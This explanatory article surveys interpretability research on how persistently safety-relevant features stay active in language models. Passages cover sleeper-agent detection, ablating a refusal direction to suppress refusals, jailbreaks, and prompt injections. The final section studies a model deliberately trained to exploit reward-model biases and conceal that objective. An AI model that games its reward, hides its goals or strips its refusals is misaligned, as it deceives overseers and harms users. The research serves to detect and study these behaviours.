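# How persistently safety-relevant features stay active in language models

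## What it means for a feature to be active

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Those used as assistants mostly give helpful answers, decline some dangerous requests and avoid stating falsehoods. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, have looked for the internal patterns that accompany these behaviors. They call a pattern a feature when it represents a concept, such as being an assistant, refusing or telling the truth. Finding a feature does not show how persistently it is active. It might be active throughout nearly everything the model processes, or only when something in the text triggers it.

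### Tokens, layers and attention

Before a model processes any text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running vector as a communication channel and called it the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result to it. In a standard model a layer has one part, called attention, that moves information between token positions, and another, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), that works on each position separately:

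vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so what one layer writes stays until another layer cancels it. For each token, the stream is a vector with hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. The value of that vector at one layer is an activation.

In models that generate text, attention lets the computation for each token use what the model computed for earlier tokens, but not later ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) observed this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. Altering those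 features at the line break changed the final word, but altering them at other tokens had no effect. A feature can therefore be active at a single token and still affect a much later word.

### From predicting text to playing the Assistant

Developers build a chat assistant in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they train the model to predict the next token across a huge collection of books, news, code and web pages. The resulting base model continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model, is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then goes on to write about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

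Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Lambert divides it into training on example dialogues, training towards the answers that people prefer, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The dialogues follow a fixed chat format in which each turn has four parts: a special opening token, a role name (system, user or assistant), the message, and a special closing token. In Lambert's example, the system message tells the model to reply in the style of a pirate, and the user then asks a question. The input ends just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the natural continuation is a reply. During training on dialogues, developers commonly score the model only on the assistant's tokens, so it learns to write replies rather than predict questions. The markers matter for what follows because they appear in every chat in a given format,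 whatever its topic.

The Assistant persona is the character who speaks in the assistant's turn. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) start from the point that predicting how a story continues requires some grasp of what its characters believe and want. On their account, a pretrained model can imitate a huge number of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. They distinguish the Assistant from the model that produces it, roughly as a reader distinguishes a character from the author. They are unsure how complete this account is, but the distinction is still useful because a feature found during a chat might represent the Assistant, the user, a character in a story the user pasted in, or something unrelated to characters.

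### Reading activations

Real activations have far too many entries to print, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take an activation *h* = (3, 4). A direction is a line in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept, written here as a vector of length one, *r* = (1, 0). The projection of *h* on *r* is the distance that *h* extends along that line:

*h* · *r* = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3

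To find a direction for refusal, researchers collect prompts that a model refuses and similar prompts that it answers, average the activations for each set, and subtract the average for the answered prompts from the average for the refused ones. They then count an activation as lying towards refusal if its projection onto this direction is large. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a direction can work without being the only way the model represents refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 sets of refusals, sorted by the reason for refusing, gave distinct directions.

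A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off activations. The plainest kind multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, adds a constant, and answers yes when the total is above zero:

*w* · *h* + *b* > 0

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in its input makes it behave dangerously. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from the difference between the model's activations on two kinds of short dialogue, such as one in which the assistant answers yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it answers no. Neither the trigger nor the dangerous behavior appeared in these dialogues, yet the detector scored a triggered input higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Such high accuracy shows that the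 activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it, since it may be left over from earlier processing.

Directions and probes both require someone to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

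Here each *d* is a direction from the dictionary, each *f* is its strength on the current token, and *b* is a constant. Training pushes the sum to match the activation while keeping the number of active entries low, so nearly every *f* is zero. For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses dictionaries of 16,384 entries, trained with a budget of 20 active entries per token on average. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active. One much-cited latent in Claude responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

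A latent is active on a token when its strength on that token is above zero. Many SAEs also give each latent a threshold and output zero for anything below it. The projection onto a direction is almost never exactly zero, so someone must choose which value counts as zero before calling the direction active.

### Changing activations

To learn whether a feature has any effect, researchers change it while the model runs. Steering adds a direction *v* to the activation, with a number *α* that sets the strength:

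*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Adding *αv* to the activation (3, 4), with *v* = (1, 0) and *α* = 2, gives (5, 4). Marks and colleagues point to latents for sarcasm, secrecy and sycophancy, which are strongly active on text in which people show those traits. When researchers added these latents to a model's activations, the Assistant itself showed the corresponding trait.

Ablation takes a feature out. For a direction of length one, the formula subtracts exactly the part of the activation that lies along it:

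*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*

Ablating a direction removes an activation's component along it, so ablating the first axis turns the activation (3, 4) into (0, 4). *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) ablated the refusal direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. This suppressed the refusal of harmful requests, and adding the direction made the models refuse harmless ones.

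These experiments can mislead too. A model may hold the same information in several places, so an ablation that changes nothing does not show that the information was unused. Steering can disturb several features at once. Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence that a direction influences behavior, but not as an explanation of how it does so.

### Three patterns of activity

Suppose a researcher records a feature on a newspaper article about football, on a chat about a soup recipe, and on a chat in which the user asks how to build a bomb. Three simple patterns are possible:

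| The feature is active on | Football article | Chat about soup | Chat about building a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| all text | active | active | active |
| all chats | inactive | active | active |
| harmful requests only | inactive | inactive | active |

Some features come close to being active on all text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents with an activation density (the share of tokens on which a latent is active) above 10% in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Some of these latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. This information is useful whatever the subject, because a model can hardly predict a full stop without some record of how long the sentence has run. Still, the SAE latents that researchers call dense are typically active on only 10% to 50% of tokens. Sun and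 colleagues suspect that the underlying direction carries the position on every token, even where the latent falls below its threshold.

A feature active on all chats might represent being an assistant. It would be active in both the soup chat and the bomb chat, but not in the football article. A refusal feature seems likely to be active only on particular content, but this needs to be measured.

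An always-on feature is active on nearly all inputs of a stated kind, and a triggered feature is active only when the input contains what the feature is about. The kind of input has to be stated because a feature that is always on in chats is triggered by the chat format relative to text in general. A researcher who records activations only from chats cannot tell whether a feature is tied to the chat format or active on all text. If the recordings come only from harmful requests, the researcher cannot tell whether the feature is responding to the harmful content, tied to the chat format, or active on all text.

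A token that occurs in every chat can still have different activations in different chats, because what the model computes at that token depends on the text before it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn were especially useful for detecting whether a conversation was harmful. A linear boundary could separate harmful from harmless conversations using those activations.

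### Persistence across inputs and persistence across tokens

Persistence can mean that a feature is active on many unrelated inputs, such as a thousand chats that share only their format. It can also mean that a feature, once active, stays active or leaves a trace over the following tokens of the same input.

Luo and colleagues measured how long that trace lasts. They took the tokens on which a latent was active and looked at the projection on its direction some number of tokens later:

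persistence = (later projection − usual projection) ÷ (projection when active − usual projection)

All three projections are averages. If the usual projection is 1, the projection when the latent is active is 5, and the projection ten tokens later is 3, persistence at ten tokens is (3 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or one half. A value of one means that the projection has not faded, and zero means that it has returned to its usual level. In two small models, the projection faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in texts spliced together from unrelated sentences. The rate also varied greatly between latents.

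They then built an SAE in which each latent carries forward a learned share of its earlier strength. Most latents carried little forward, but a small group, the slow latents, carried a lot. In a test with prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material a model is processing, the slow latents kept evidence of the injection readable over long texts. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds in a similar idea from the start, training latents for high-level content to stay similar from one token to the next and leaving the rest free to fluctuate.

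A feature can persist within a document without being common across documents, or the reverse. A latent that responds to a prompt injection could remain active for thousands of tokens in one document and be absent from the next hundred. Sun and colleagues describe a dense latent that promotes or suppresses tokens beginning with the letter M. It is active on about 15% of tokens in a broad mix of text, and presumably switches on and off as the likely next word changes. The Assistant persona may be present at the start of every chat and still weaken during a long one. Anthropic has observed such drift along the Assistant Axis, a direction that runs from the average of many role-played characters to the default persona.

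Counting how often a latent is active can mislead in another way. Sun and colleagues found pairs of latents that stay active over long stretches of text and seem to mark whichever topic is current. In one text, a pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. These latents would look persistent across inputs if we only counted how often they were active, but they may not stand for the same concept in any two inputs.

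### Why the difference matters for safety

A safeguard that needs a trigger can fail to trigger at more than one point. The model has to register that a request is harmful, and that has to lead to a refusal. As part of its background, *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Zhao and colleagues, who extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. They found that under some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, a model could still represent a request as harmful but not refuse it.

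A safeguard that depends on the chat format can fail when the format changes. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested models trained on another model's outputs by giving them harmful requests with parts of the format removed. Under several of the altered formats, these models remained less safe than they had been before that training, and the difference was largest without the tokens that mark beginnings and endings. The effect of removing the role names varied by model, and no single part of the format accounted for the loss of safety. The experiments measured behavior, so they do not show which features were responsible.

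A feature that is always active does not need a trigger, so if it pushes a model towards careful behavior, it might do so even in situations that the developers never foresaw. But a feature could be always active without affecting behavior, since unused information can be present in the residual stream on every token. A feature with the same value in every chat also cannot distinguish a dangerous request from a harmless one, so it can only push equally on both or act together with features that vary.

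## How persistence is measured, and what the tools miss

### Counting tokens and counting inputs

If a latent is active on 300 of the 10,000 tokens in a collection of text, its activation density in that collection is 0.03:

density = tokens on which the latent is active ÷ all tokens

Density does not show how the active tokens are spread. All 300 could lie in one document, or three could lie in each of a hundred documents. Counting inputs separates these cases:

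share of inputs = inputs with at least one active token ÷ all inputs

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) scores each latent as present or absent in a whole text. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026), a study of search across languages, computes the share of texts in which a latent is present separately for each language, because a latent that is common in Finnish can be rare in the whole collection.

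Long inputs inflate the share of inputs in which a latent is active at least once. If a latent is active on a random 1% of tokens, the chance that it is active at least once in *n* tokens is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten tokens and 99% for five hundred. In long chats, such a latent would count as active in nearly every input, although it is inactive on 99% of tokens. A stricter measure might count only inputs in which the latent is active on at least half of the tokens.

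Density also depends on how researchers built the SAE. The average density is the average number of latents active per token divided by the size of the dictionary. With 20 active latents out of 16,384, it is about 0.001. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) included a dictionary of 2,048 latents with 512 active at a time, which makes the average density 0.25, so a latent with that density would be unremarkable there but extreme in the larger dictionary.

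Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the usual sparsity penalty controls only this average, so training favors neither a dictionary in which every latent is active occasionally nor one in which a few are active constantly and the rest hardly ever.

### Comparing chats with plain text

To find features tied to the chat format, researchers can divide one density by another:

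chat ratio = density in chats ÷ density in plain text

A latent with a density of 0.6 in chats and 0.003 in plain text has a ratio of 200, but so does one with densities of 0.0002 and 0.000001, which is active on only one chat token in five thousand. The ratio shows how much more often a latent is active in chats than in plain text, but not how persistently it is active, and it is undefined when the latent is never active in plain text. Reporting both densities is safer.

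An invented example shows how much the choice of text matters. Say an SAE's training mix is 90% web text and 10% chats, and 60% of the chat tokens are in the assistant's turns. Those turns then make up 6% of the mix. One latent is active on every assistant-turn token and nowhere else:

| Text on which density is measured | Density |
|---|---|
| whole training mix | 0.06 |
| web text | 0 |
| chats | 0.6 |
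| assistant turns | 1 |

Researchers commonly call a latent dense when its density, the share of tokens on which it is active, is above 0.1. A latent that is active on every assistant-turn token and no others has a density of 0.06 in a dataset where those tokens make up 6% of the total. It counts as sparse, even though it is active throughout the model's replies. Doubling the share of chats in the dataset would raise its density to 0.12 and make it dense, with no change in the model. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a related worry, that an SAE may learn the features of a dataset rather than those of the model.

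### Splitting the variance of a projection

For a direction, researchers can ask how much the projection varies from one input to another and how much it varies within each input. If all inputs have the same length, the two parts add up exactly:

total variance = variance of the input averages + average variance within inputs

Take two invented inputs of two tokens each:

| Projections in input 1 | Projections in input 2 | Between inputs | Within inputs |
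|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 8, 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 2, 8 | 2, 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |

The top row could be a feature for a chat's topic, and the middle row could be a feature for punctuation. The bottom row is a constant feature. It has no variance to split, so only its average projection of 5 distinguishes it from a feature absent from both inputs.

Some tools keep only the variation between inputs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an experiment in which Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the residual stream of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct over each turn of a chat and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test chat, the model answered a number puzzle wrongly. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

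A judge model preferred the turn-averaged latents to ordinary latents 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. The averaged latents were less useful for picking out one turn from ten, with 74% accuracy against 95%, because ordinary latents often record specific words. Averaging makes features that last for a whole turn easier to see, but it doesn't help with a feature that has the same value in every turn, because that feature is just as constant after averaging.

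### Where zero lies

The SAE determines when a latent counts as active. Many SAEs, including those in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, use the threshold rule described earlier, which *LangFIR* (2026) calls JumpReLU. Training sets a separate threshold for each latent while penalizing the number of active latents (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). Each threshold is therefore a compromise between accuracy and sparsity, and is not necessarily the point at which the feature starts to affect the model.

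Another common design, TopK, keeps the *k* strongest latents on each token and sets the others to zero. A latent can therefore have the same strength on two tokens but be active on only the first, because at least *k* other latents are stronger on the second. Selecting by strength can also miss features that are weak but influential. When Olmo and colleagues disturbed a model's activations, the effects of equal-sized disturbances differed by up to a factor of a thousand, depending on their direction.

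A direction has no built-in threshold for being active, so how persistent it appears depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Suppose, as an invented example, that projections on a refusal direction average 1 on plain text, 4 on harmless chats and 6 on harmful chats. With a cutoff of 0, refusal counts as active on all three. With a cutoff of 2.5 it counts as active only in the chats, and with a cutoff of 5 only in the harmful ones.

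Researchers can make the choice explicit by measuring from a reference text:

relative projection = (projection − reference average) ÷ reference standard deviation

Harmless chats with a projection of 4 onto the refusal direction have a relative projection of (4 − 1) ÷ 0.5, or 6, if the reference is plain text with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. By this measure, refusal is well above its plain-text level in every chat. The same chats score 0 if harmless chats are the reference. A claim that a direction is "always active" therefore needs to include the reference.

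Ablation results also depend on the choice of baseline. The formula given earlier sets the projection to 0. Researchers often set it to an average value instead, to disturb the model less, and Sun and colleagues used the value in the SAE's bias, the constant *b* in its formula. A perfectly constant feature is already at its average, so setting it to the average changes nothing, and the experiment would show no effect even if the model depended on the feature for every reply.

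### Why a constant feature disappears

The table of variances already hinted at a blind spot, and a little algebra shows that it affects the two standard tools. Write each activation as a part *c* that is the same on every input and a part *v* that varies:

*h* = *c* + *v*

To find a direction, researchers subtract one group's average from another's:

(*c* + average *v* in group A) − (*c* + average *v* in group B) = average *v* in A − average *v* in B

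Subtracting one group's average activation from another's cancels any constant part they share. If harmful chats average (3, 5) and harmless chats average (1, 5), the difference is (2, 0), and the shared 5 disappears. A trained probe can't use the constant part to tell the groups apart either. If the activation *h* is the sum of a varying part *v* and a constant part *c*, the probe computes *w* · *h* + *b* = *w* · *v* + (*w* · *c* + *b*), where the bracket is the same number for every chat. The Assistant Axis is also a difference of averages, so it omits whatever the default persona has in common with the role-played characters.

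SAEs lose the constant part in another way. An SAE could represent *c* with a latent that has the same strength on every token, or it could add *c* to its bias. Both give the same reconstruction, but the latent takes up one of the *k* places or incurs a sparsity penalty on every token, while the bias does neither. In the design that Gao and colleagues describe, the SAE subtracts its bias from the activation before computing any latents, and adds it back at the end. Once the bias contains *c*, no latent receives it, so a researcher reading through the dictionary will not find a latent for *c* to label.

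In practice, few features are perfectly constant, and training does not always find the solution with the lowest loss. If a projection averages 5 and moves between 4 and 6, the bias can represent the average while latents represent the deviations, perhaps one for values above 5 and another, pointing the opposite way, for values below it. Each latent would be active on about half of the tokens or fewer, even though the projection never comes near zero.

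Some evidence supports this kind of spillover. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents whose directions are close to the direction of the SAE's bias, and the workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also reports an unusually high similarity between dense latents and the bias. Neither study tested whether the deviations of a nearly constant feature are the cause.

Whether a feature is constant depends on the SAE's training text. A feature that is active in every chat varies across a mix of chats and web pages, so a latent can represent it. If the SAE is trained only on chats, the same feature is constant and the bias can represent it instead. According to Smith and colleagues, the original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models were trained on ordinary pretraining data formatted as user prompts, without replies from the model. If the argument above is right, a feature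 tied to the user's turn could have ended up in the bias, and features of the assistant's turn would have been hard to learn.

Smith and colleagues tried two remedies, training new SAEs only on chat data and further training the existing ones on it. Both made latents better at detecting harmful requests, by about the same amount. But no single latent matched a linear probe on the raw activations, which was almost perfect even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The researchers did not check whether any always-on feature had reappeared.

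### Comparing one model with another

A constant part that training has added shows up when researchers run the model and its predecessor on the same tokens and subtract:

*δ* = *h* after training − *h* before training

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 models, each with extra training on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They averaged *δ* at each of the first five tokens across 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. When they translated the average difference into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model. Adding the difference to the activations made a model write about that subject in reply to unrelated requests.

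An AI agent with access to the results identified the broad subject of the training data for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

They attribute the trace to every training example sharing a subject, which let a model lower its training error by representing that subject all the time. In an experiment that supports this, they replaced the part of the activation along *δ* with its value in the original model. Predictions on the narrow training data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on general text improved in two of them. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, even one sample for every ten, weakened the trace considerably.

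So training can create a feature that is active even on unrelated text, and the method can detect it. The same study found little or no such trace after broad training in the style of chat tuning. This is evidence against post-training adding a large "I am an assistant" signal to all text. But the main experiments used web pages, so post-training may still add a signal that is constant across chats.

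Subtracting one model from another misses any constant that pretraining created and post-training left unchanged, because it is in both models and cancels. To detect it, researchers have to compare kinds of text within one model, for example by subtracting the average activation on web pages from the average on chats. That difference includes everything that distinguishes chats from web pages, such as vocabulary and length, so further tests are needed to learn what it represents. Neither comparison reveals a component that is the same in both models and on all text.

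Crosscoders combine the comparison of models with a dictionary. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of two models at once. It uses the same latent strengths for both but gives each model its own directions and its own bias:

base model: *h* ≈ *b*₁ + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

chat model: *h* ≈ *b*₂ + *f*₁*e*₁ + *f*₂*e*₂ + …

A latent counts as chat-only if its direction has almost no length in the base model. A constant that chat training added might not appear among these latents, because the crosscoder can represent it in the difference between its bias terms, *b*₂ and *b*₁.

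Crosscoders can also show differences between models that don't exist. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. When they trained the crosscoder with a common sparsity penalty, 3,176 latents appeared to be unique to the chat model, but most were not. Sometimes the penalty had shrunk a latent's weak base-model direction to zero, and sometimes other latents represented the same information in the base model. A crosscoder that used a variant of TopK largely avoided both errors.

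Researchers also measured what a crosscoder misses. They put its reconstruction of the chat model's activations into the base model's activations, then ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Over whole replies, this closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions. Putting in the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more, although the reconstruction did much better near the start of a reply. A lasting influence on the later part of a reply could therefore be present in the activations without having its own latent.

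### What dense latents represent

A feature that is active on most text would appear in a dictionary as a dense latent, if it appeared at all. Many researchers had assumed that dense latents were noise from training. Sun and colleagues tested this on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the latents with a density above 0.1 from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of sparser latents.

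After the dense directions were removed, almost no new dense latents formed, while the control SAE still had plenty. This suggests that dense latents are not a by-product of training. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents also leveled off early in training, so longer training would not have removed them.

Most dense latents came in pairs that point in opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared how each latent reads from the activation and how it writes back to the reconstruction:

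pair score = similarity of reading directions × similarity of writing directions

Similarity is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, so an opposite pair scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. Each latent's score is its highest with any other latent. Most latents with a density above 0.3 scored above 0.9.

Some latents form pairs because a latent's strength cannot be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs one latent for each sign. The workshop paper reports that the two members of a pair are never active together, so their densities can be added. If one is active on 40% of tokens and the other on 35%, the line they share is in use on 75% of tokens, but a list of individual latents shows only the two separate figures.

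Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes with automatic tests:

| Class | What the latents follow | Test | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | rank correlation above 0.4 | sentence and paragraph early, whole text throughout |
| Context binding | the current topic of a passage | steering changes the topic as predicted in over 75% of cases | mostly middle layers |
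| Entropy | how spread out the next-token probabilities are | over 0.2 of the reading direction lies where it barely affects token scores | last layers |
| Letters | the first letter of the next token | 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter | last layer |
| Parts of speech | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, against function words | word class predicts activity with a score above 0.75 | early layers |
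| Principal component | the direction in which activations vary most | similarity above 0.75 | various layers |

The tests for the position class used projections rather than thresholded strengths. Latents that follow paragraphs did not react to line breaks inserted only for formatting, which suggests that they respond to real paragraph changes.

Context binding was the hardest class to establish, because a latent that stands for "the current topic" is difficult to tell from one with a vague meaning of its own. Sun and colleagues had the model continue a text while they steered it towards one latent in a pair, then asked a judge model which latent's earlier passages the continuation resembled. For the best pairs, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This fits the idea that such a latent takes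 its meaning from the text at hand, though Sun and colleagues do not regard it as proof.

The entropy class shows how a dense feature can affect every prediction without favoring any word. These latents lie along directions that have little direct effect on next-token scores, but they add to the length of the residual stream. The model divides by that length before it computes the scores, so a longer vector means smaller scores and less confident predictions. Ablating one pair made the model's predictions more confident, and the effect shrank when the researchers held the divisor fixed. These latents made up 40% of all dense latents at the last layer.

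None of the six classes concerns safety, honesty or being an assistant. This is unsurprising because Gemma 2 2B is a pretrained model rather than a chat assistant, and the densities came from general text, so the invented assistant latent above would have had nothing to respond to. The findings show that a model can use features that are active on a large share of all text, and that those identified so far mostly track grammar, position and confidence. They cannot show whether a chat model has features that are active throughout its chats. Even in this model, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents.

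### Dense latents in chat models

There is less evidence from chat models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson examined the ten densest features in a dictionary of 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The dictionary was a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the MLPs add to the residual stream rather than the stream itself. Chen and Batson could suggest a meaning for six of the ten features. Many concerned tokenization or grammar, such as content words, line breaks, commas and places where a sentence might end. Sun and colleagues found similar features in a model without chat training, though the transcoder's features did not form opposite pairs.

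Four of the ten densest features have no interpretation, and a list this short can leave out persistent features. Commas and content words occur in all text, so their features will rank above a feature that is active only in the assistant's turns, unless those turns make up most of the sample.

Smith and colleagues tried to get rid of dense latents in SAEs trained on chat data from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They extended the usual penalty with a term that grows with the square of each latent's density. One latent with a density of 0.5 and ten latents with densities of 0.05 have the same total density, so the usual penalty is the same for both. The squared densities add up to 0.25 for the single latent and 0.025 for the ten, so the new term penalizes the single latent much more heavily.

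Penalizing dense latents removed most of those with densities above about 0.1 and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Smith and colleagues doubted that this was an improvement, because the dense latents might have represented something real and the penalty might only have split each of them into several sparser ones. Such a penalty discourages features that stay active throughout every reply, so the absence of dense latents in an SAE trained this way is weak evidence that the model has no such features.

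Massive activations are another reason not to read too much into single latents. These are extremely large values that some models produce in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models and found that these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of latents, and the combination changed each time they trained one. They ranked latents by how much damage ablating each one caused. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents, depending on the model, had no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same data, compared with an average of 19 to 27 for 50 latents picked at random.

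The dominant direction also flatters the SAE's score. If it holds a share *w* of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

error on everything else ≈ reported error ÷ (1 − *w*)

When the dominant direction holds 99% of the variance (*w* = 0.99), a reported error of 0.1% means an error of 10% on the rest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that explained 99.96% of the variance missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction. A weak but steady feature for being an assistant could be in that missing third without visibly affecting the score. The variance split described earlier has the same weakness when the direction under study overlaps with the dominant one, because a few very large values at the first token can outweigh all the others. Leaving out the first token cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it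 stayed at 99.7%.

To address this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. Between 73% and 99.5% of the 50 most important latents then recurred from one SAE to the next. Across whole dictionaries, though, the proportion stayed between 44% and 68%, so much of any dictionary is still specific to one training run. The two Gemma 2 models were the least affected of the ten, which makes it less likely that massive activations distorted the classes Sun and colleagues found.

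In the workshop paper, the space that dense latents span together was stable when training started from different random values, but the individual latents were not. The density of one latent therefore depends partly on chance in training, so a projection onto the shared space is better evidence that a feature persists.

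## Features that switch on whenever the chat format appears

The clearest measured case of a feature that follows the chat format comes from a model that researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained to misbehave.

### A model trained to exploit its grader

Developers often train a chat model by having a second model, called a reward model, score its replies. The reward model imitates human judgments, but biases can lead it to give high scores to replies that people would not prefer. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a model built to exploit such biases. The researchers made up 52 biases, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and trained the model on invented documents that presented them as findings of a study at Oxford. They then trained it to act on all but five of the biases in chats and penalized it for mentioning them.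 The model began to act on the remaining five too.

Lindsey and colleagues examined this model with a transcoder of 10 million features, trained on pretraining text and the invented documents but not on chats. In that text, one feature was active almost only where a document mentioned the Oxford study or its biases. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, each once in chat format and once as plain text. The feature was active in all 100 chats and in one of the plain texts, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. That request fits the feature's label, since one of the invented biases concerns poems.

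Five more features seemed related to the biases, although the texts on which they were most active were harder to interpret:

| Feature | Active in chats | Active in the same texts without chat format |
|---|---|---|
| main bias feature | 100% | 1% |
| related feature A | 100% | 0% |
| related feature B | 19% | 1% |
| related feature C | 68% | 0% |
| related feature D | 92% | 0% |
| related feature E | 100% | 3% |

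Because the words were the same in both conditions, the difference must come from the format. The format makes Feature B much more likely to be active, but it is still sometimes inactive. The main feature was active in all 100 chats, which is enough to set a rough lower limit on how often it is active in chats of this kind. If the true share were 97%, the probability of finding it active in all 100 would be only about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the true share is probably higher. However, all the chats were single short messages, so the count does not show whether the feature stays active throughout a long conversation.

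The choice of training text may have helped make this feature visible. A transcoder trained only on chats, where the feature is nearly constant, might have absorbed it into its bias term.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) report in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that Gurnee and colleagues translated activations into the words they make more likely later in the text. In a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, these words included "reward" and "bias". The activations came from prompts that elicit the behavior, so the result does not show whether the same content is present in every chat.

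### From a constant feature to an occasional behavior

A model with bias features active in every chat does not recommend chocolate in every chat. To find out why, Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the next token. One of the held-back biases is that reward models like a poem to be followed by a rhyme about the poem itself. In the graph for such a reply, the effect builds up in stages:

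1. Features for the chat format and for AI activate the bias features.
2. The bias features and a group of poetry features together activate features for adding something to a text that seems finished.
3. Those features raise the probability of "And now", the words with which the extra rhyme begins.

Simple arithmetic shows how a constant input can have an occasional effect. Suppose that the feature for adding something becomes active only when its inputs total more than 3. In this invented example, the bias feature contributes 2 in every chat and a poem contributes 2:

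| | No poem | Poem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0 | 2 |
| Chat | 2 | 4 |

The total exceeds 3 only when a chat contains a poem. Removing the bias feature lowers that total to 2, and the behavior disappears. The behavior therefore depends on the bias feature, even though that feature is constant and carries no information about whether the chat contains a poem.

To test the graphs, the researchers inhibited the bias features in the model itself and measured how often the behaviors still occurred. The legal example began with a question about top law schools. After listing some, the model usually went on to tell the user either to call the emergency number 9-1-1 on witnessing a crime or to vote:

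| Behavior | Did the model practice it in training? | Normal | Bias features inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| rhyme about the poem | no | about 48% | about 12% |
| advice to call 9-1-1 | no | 42% | 6% |
| advice to vote | yes | 56% | 0% |

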